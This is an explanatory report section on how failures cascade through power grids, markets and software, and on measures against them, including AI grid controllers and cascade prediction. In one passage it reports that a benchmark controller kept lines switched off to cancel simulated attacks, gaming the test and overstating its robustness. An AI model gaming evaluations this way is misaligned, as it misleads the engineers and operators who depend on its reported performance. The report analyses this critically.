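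A backup helps less when it depends on the same things as the system it backs up. If a controller fails 1% of the time and an independent backup fails 5% of the time, both are down at the same time 0.05% of the time. If both also need a network connection that fails 0.5% of the time, that rises to about 0.55%, eleven times as much. An independent backup needs its own power, communications and data, which cost money even in years when nobody uses the backup.

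### Adding slack

Grid operators have to ensure that the system can survive the failure of any single component (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, *RL2Grid*, 2025). Engineers call this the N-1 rule. Software simulates the loss of each component in turn, and operators correct any overload this reveals before a real failure can cause it.

If $n$ equal lines run in parallel, this rule limits each to $(n-1)/n$ of its capacity, which is 50% with two lines and 90% with ten. Surviving any two failures would lower the limit for ten lines to 80%. It would also require many more simulations, because a grid with 186 lines has 186 possible single-line failures but 17,205 possible pairs.

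In the utility records described earlier, 84% of cascades ended with their first generation. That is consistent with the rule working, but we can't tell from the records how many cascades would have continued without it. The rule protects less when many parts fail for the same reason, as when data centres across northern Virginia disconnected at once.

Operators often keep this margin through redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. Better software can lower the cost. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) reports that choosing better switch settings reduced simulated redispatch by about 7% in a test on German grid operators' data covering every hour of 71 past days. The median calculation took 34 minutes of processor time, so the method suits planning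 better than emergencies. Operators also said that some of the proposed actions might not be worth the effort of coordinating with power station staff.

### Breaking reinforcing loops

**Retries.** Making programs wait longer between retries spreads out a short burst of requests, but in a long overload each request still leads to just as many attempts, only later. Capping retries as a share of new requests works better. With up to five retries per request, the simulated server described earlier was sure to recover only below about 1.7 new requests a second. If retries could add no more than 10% to the number of new requests, that limit would rise to about 9 a second. With such a cap, some requests fail that would have succeeded on one more attempt.

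**Load shedding.** When a grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency falls, and more generators may disconnect to avoid damage. Automatic relays interrupt this loop by cutting off some customers, which is called load shedding. In Great Britain on 9 August 2019, relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers after several generators failed. The rest of the grid kept running, and network companies restored supply within about 45 minutes. Load shedding harms a few customers to protect the rest, so someone has to decide in advance which customers to disconnect.

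**Trading halts.** A halt gives buyers time to arrive and lets traders check whether a price is real, as the five-second pause did in the 2010 flash crash. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, they stop trading until the next day. Falls of 7% triggered four halts in March 2020. The market kept working afterwards, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. During a halt, investors who need cash can't sell their shares.

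In a **staged rollout**, a company sends an update to a few machines first and reverses it automatically if they fail. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without such stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had already affected about 8.5 million computers, many of which needed repair by hand. A first stage of 1% might have limited the damage to about 85,000 computers. Automatic reversal without stages would have helped much less, because crashed computers often couldn't receive the correction.

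Testing an update on a small group of machines before releasing it more widely can miss rare faults. If an update crashes one machine in 1,000, a trial on 100 machines has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A trial would need about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance.

Staging also delays security patches. The ESRB warns that AI has cut the time available to patch a flaw from weeks to hours. It adds that the testing required by regulations keeps systems stable but can delay defences. A bank that spends a day on each of three stages is safer from a bad patch but leaves some machines open to attack for up to three days. A staging rule that suits ordinary updates may therefore be too slow for a flaw that attackers are already using.

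### Recovering faster

The HSToday opinion column *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* recommends manual overrides, independent monitoring and clear fallback procedures, so that AI adds to traditional controls without replacing them. This requires people who can still run the systems without AI.

The expense of trained crews is hard to justify by the average outage time they save. Say a utility has one major cascade every ten years, and trained crews can restore power in 4 hours instead of 12. The crews save an average of only 48 minutes of outage a year, but they save all eight hours in one day, which can be enough to restore power before hospitals and telephone networks exhaust their batteries.

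Rehearsals can also show whether the restart itself causes an overload. Suppose 1,000 servers try to reconnect at once to a manager that can handle 20 a second, and each gives up after 10 seconds. Only the first 200 reconnect in time. The other 800 try again, while the manager may still be working on their abandoned requests. If engineers instead admit 20 servers a second, all 1,000 reconnect in 50 seconds. AWS's engineers had to work out a similar limit during its October 2025 outage.

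### AI that stabilises a grid

AI could also help stop cascades by finding ways to relieve overloaded lines. In 2019, the French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, to explore this. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the competitions, in which an AI agent runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A line disconnects if it stays overloaded too long. The agent can change what power stations produce, which is expensive, or reroute power by switching lines and connections inside substations, which costs almost nothing.

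Choosing an action is difficult because a single substation in the larger test grids can have over 65,000 configurations. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by searching ahead and playing against itself, to this problem. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for a 2026 successor to the competitions. The controller uses optimisation to propose actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best.

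| Study | Simulated grid | Length of each run | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 substations | 4 weeks | Survived 98.4% of the period on average |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14 substations | A month | Survived 99% of the period |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 36 and 118 substations | A month | Survived at most 29% of the period |
| Krame Kadurha and colleagues | 118 substations | 1 week | Completed 189 of 208 runs |

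In tests by Zetto and colleagues, the small grid ran for only 10.5% of the period without intervention. So AI control helps a great deal in simulation, but success on a small grid is weak evidence of success on a larger one. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods and limited each training run to 48 hours, so their results on larger grids show the limits of those methods, not of AI in general.

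Searching ahead seems to matter more than what the system has learned. Zetto and colleagues' search still survived about 90% of the period without its learned guidance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found no detectable benefit from adding learned parts to earlier versions of their controller. One learned policy performed worse after training than before.

The 189 completed runs also overstate how well that controller copes with failures. The benchmark attacks the grid by disconnecting lines, but it cancels an attack in a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line switched off in each of three regions. In 764 local runs, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. A real attacker could choose another line and exploit the grid's reduced spare capacity. Without this trick, the controller still completed 679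 of the 764 runs, compared with 706 with the trick and 152 when no action was taken.

A failure in one week out of eleven would be unacceptable in a control room, though the benchmark's simulated attacks are far more frequent than real line failures. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) also concludes that learning-based methods fail in a significant share of scenarios, but its source for this is from 2022. The simulations advance in five-minute steps, so they can't show whether an AI controller could have stopped the Iberian collapse in its final 38 seconds.

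Another approach changes how easily current flows through particular lines. In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026), an AI controller responded to simulated faults on single lines. Placing the devices that adjust the lines on five important ones worked nearly as well as placing them everywhere, at less than 5% of the cost. The paper prices each device at $20 million, so five would still cost about $100 million. The researchers haven't fully validated the method with existing dispatch systems.

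### Predicting where a cascade will go

Operators could intervene earlier if they knew which parts would fail next. *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* (Tang, Piao and colleagues, 2025) presents I³, a model trained to predict from the first failures which nodes will have failed by the end of a cascade. It uses graph neural networks, which learn from both the nodes and the connections between them.

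The model was tested on a simulated city with electricity, road and communication networks, and on 684 cascade records from the Bonneville Power Administration. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen node that fails than to a randomly chosen node that survives. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | I³: AUC | Best rival: AUC | Predicted failures that were correct | Actual failures that I³ found |
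|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 0.95 | 0.76 | 72% | 93% |
| Bonneville records | 0.97 | 0.92 | 83% | 94% |

The paper's headline 32% improvement in AUC compares I³ with a weaker competing method that scored 0.72 in the simulated city. The improvement over the best competing method was 25% in the simulated city and 5% on the real records. Each score on the real records had a reported spread of at least 0.16, so a gap of 0.05 is weak evidence that I³ is better. The records also come from an electric utility, so they are better evidence about power failures than about failures of roads or telephone masts.

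A model that finds 93% of failures could help engineers decide where to send crews. Using it to disconnect equipment automatically would be riskier, because in the simulated city 28% of the nodes it predicted would fail would have survived. It also predicts only the final set of failures, so operators can't use it to estimate how long they have to respond.

### Measures that backfire

Preventing small failures can make large ones worse. In the sandpile model, load arrives at a steady rate and leaves only through cascades. Over a long period,

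$$\text{cascades per year} \times \text{average load released} = \text{load added per year}.$$

If operators halve the number of cascades without changing the load added, the average cascade releases twice as much load. Physicists have found that deliberately triggering small avalanches in models where load builds up and is released this way makes large ones rarer.

Unmet needs for maintenance and new lines can pile up like sand, though electricity itself doesn't. If demand grows 2% a year, a line running at 80% of its capacity will reach its limit in a little over 11 years. An AI controller that reroutes a tenth of the line's power could postpone this by about five years. The delay helps if the utility uses it to build a new line. But the utility might take the lack of overloads as a sign that no new line is needed, and the line would then reach its limit when neighbouring lines have less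 spare capacity to take its load. That response is a conjecture, and regular checks of spare capacity would prevent it.

A protective system can also do harm directly. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested OptimCVXPY, an existing program that adjusts generators and batteries to relieve overloads. Used alone, it completed 70 of the 764 runs, fewer than half as many as doing nothing. In 485 runs, it led to a state in which the generators couldn't balance supply with demand within their own limits. But it was the most valuable part of the full controller, which simulated proposed actions before taking them. Removing it cut completed runs from 706 to 631.

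Training an AI to respect a limit doesn't guarantee that it will. When Marchesini and colleagues penalised agents for overloading lines, the overloads became more severe, probably because the penalty made the whole task harder to learn.

People can also react to a safeguard in ways that defeat it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Traders who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before trading stopped. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it. The two thresholds were so close together that prices could reach the second within minutes of trading resuming.

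### Rules in force and proposals

Most binding rules apply to the grid or the market, whatever software runs it.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grids must survive any single failure | In force in the US and the EU |
| Relays disconnect customers when frequency falls too far | In force in the US and the EU |
| Power stations that can restart a dead grid must test this at least every three years | In force in the US and the EU |
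| Exchanges must be able to halt trading | In force in the US and the EU |
| Financial firms must assess their dependence on technology suppliers and plan how to leave critical ones | In force in the EU since January 2025 |
| Data centres must stay connected through brief grid disturbances | Not yet in force in the US |
| Essential services must define a minimum level they can deliver in a crisis | Proposed in the US in 2024 |

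The last proposal comes from PCAST (2024), a council that advised the US president on science and technology. Operators can test their systems against a minimum level of service. For example, a water company could check whether it can supply half its customers for three days without AI. PCAST also recommended a national observatory to find weaknesses in infrastructure.

Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want governments and companies to adopt remedies now, before AI becomes so embedded that changes are too costly. They argue that investment in AI is strong enough to cover the expense. The case for acting early is stronger for measures that are hard to add later, such as independent backups and manual controls, than for ones that engineers can change quickly, such as a cap on retries.

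Researchers also propose limiting what AI may do. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend "bounded autonomy" for AI in critical infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar approach in more detail: narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to reverse changes, and human approval for important actions. These limits make failures less likely to spread and easier to recover from, but they slow the AI down, which could be harmful in an emergency that lasts seconds. Operators could let the AI take a few fast actions that they have tested in advance and require approval for the rest.

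The European Systemic Risk Board concludes that no fully effective set of protections against AI-driven cyber risk to finance exists yet. It calls for coordination among AI providers, software companies, financial firms and public authorities, because none of them can manage the risk alone.

Reid and colleagues explain why coordination becomes harder as AI agents spread. A company that runs all the agents in a system can isolate or stop any of them. When several companies share a platform, each controls only its own agents and needs the others to agree on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority can enforce such rules. A grid operator can apply the N-1 rule because it can see its whole grid and give orders to the power stations on it, but nobody can see and direct all the AI agents that belong to thousands of different companies.
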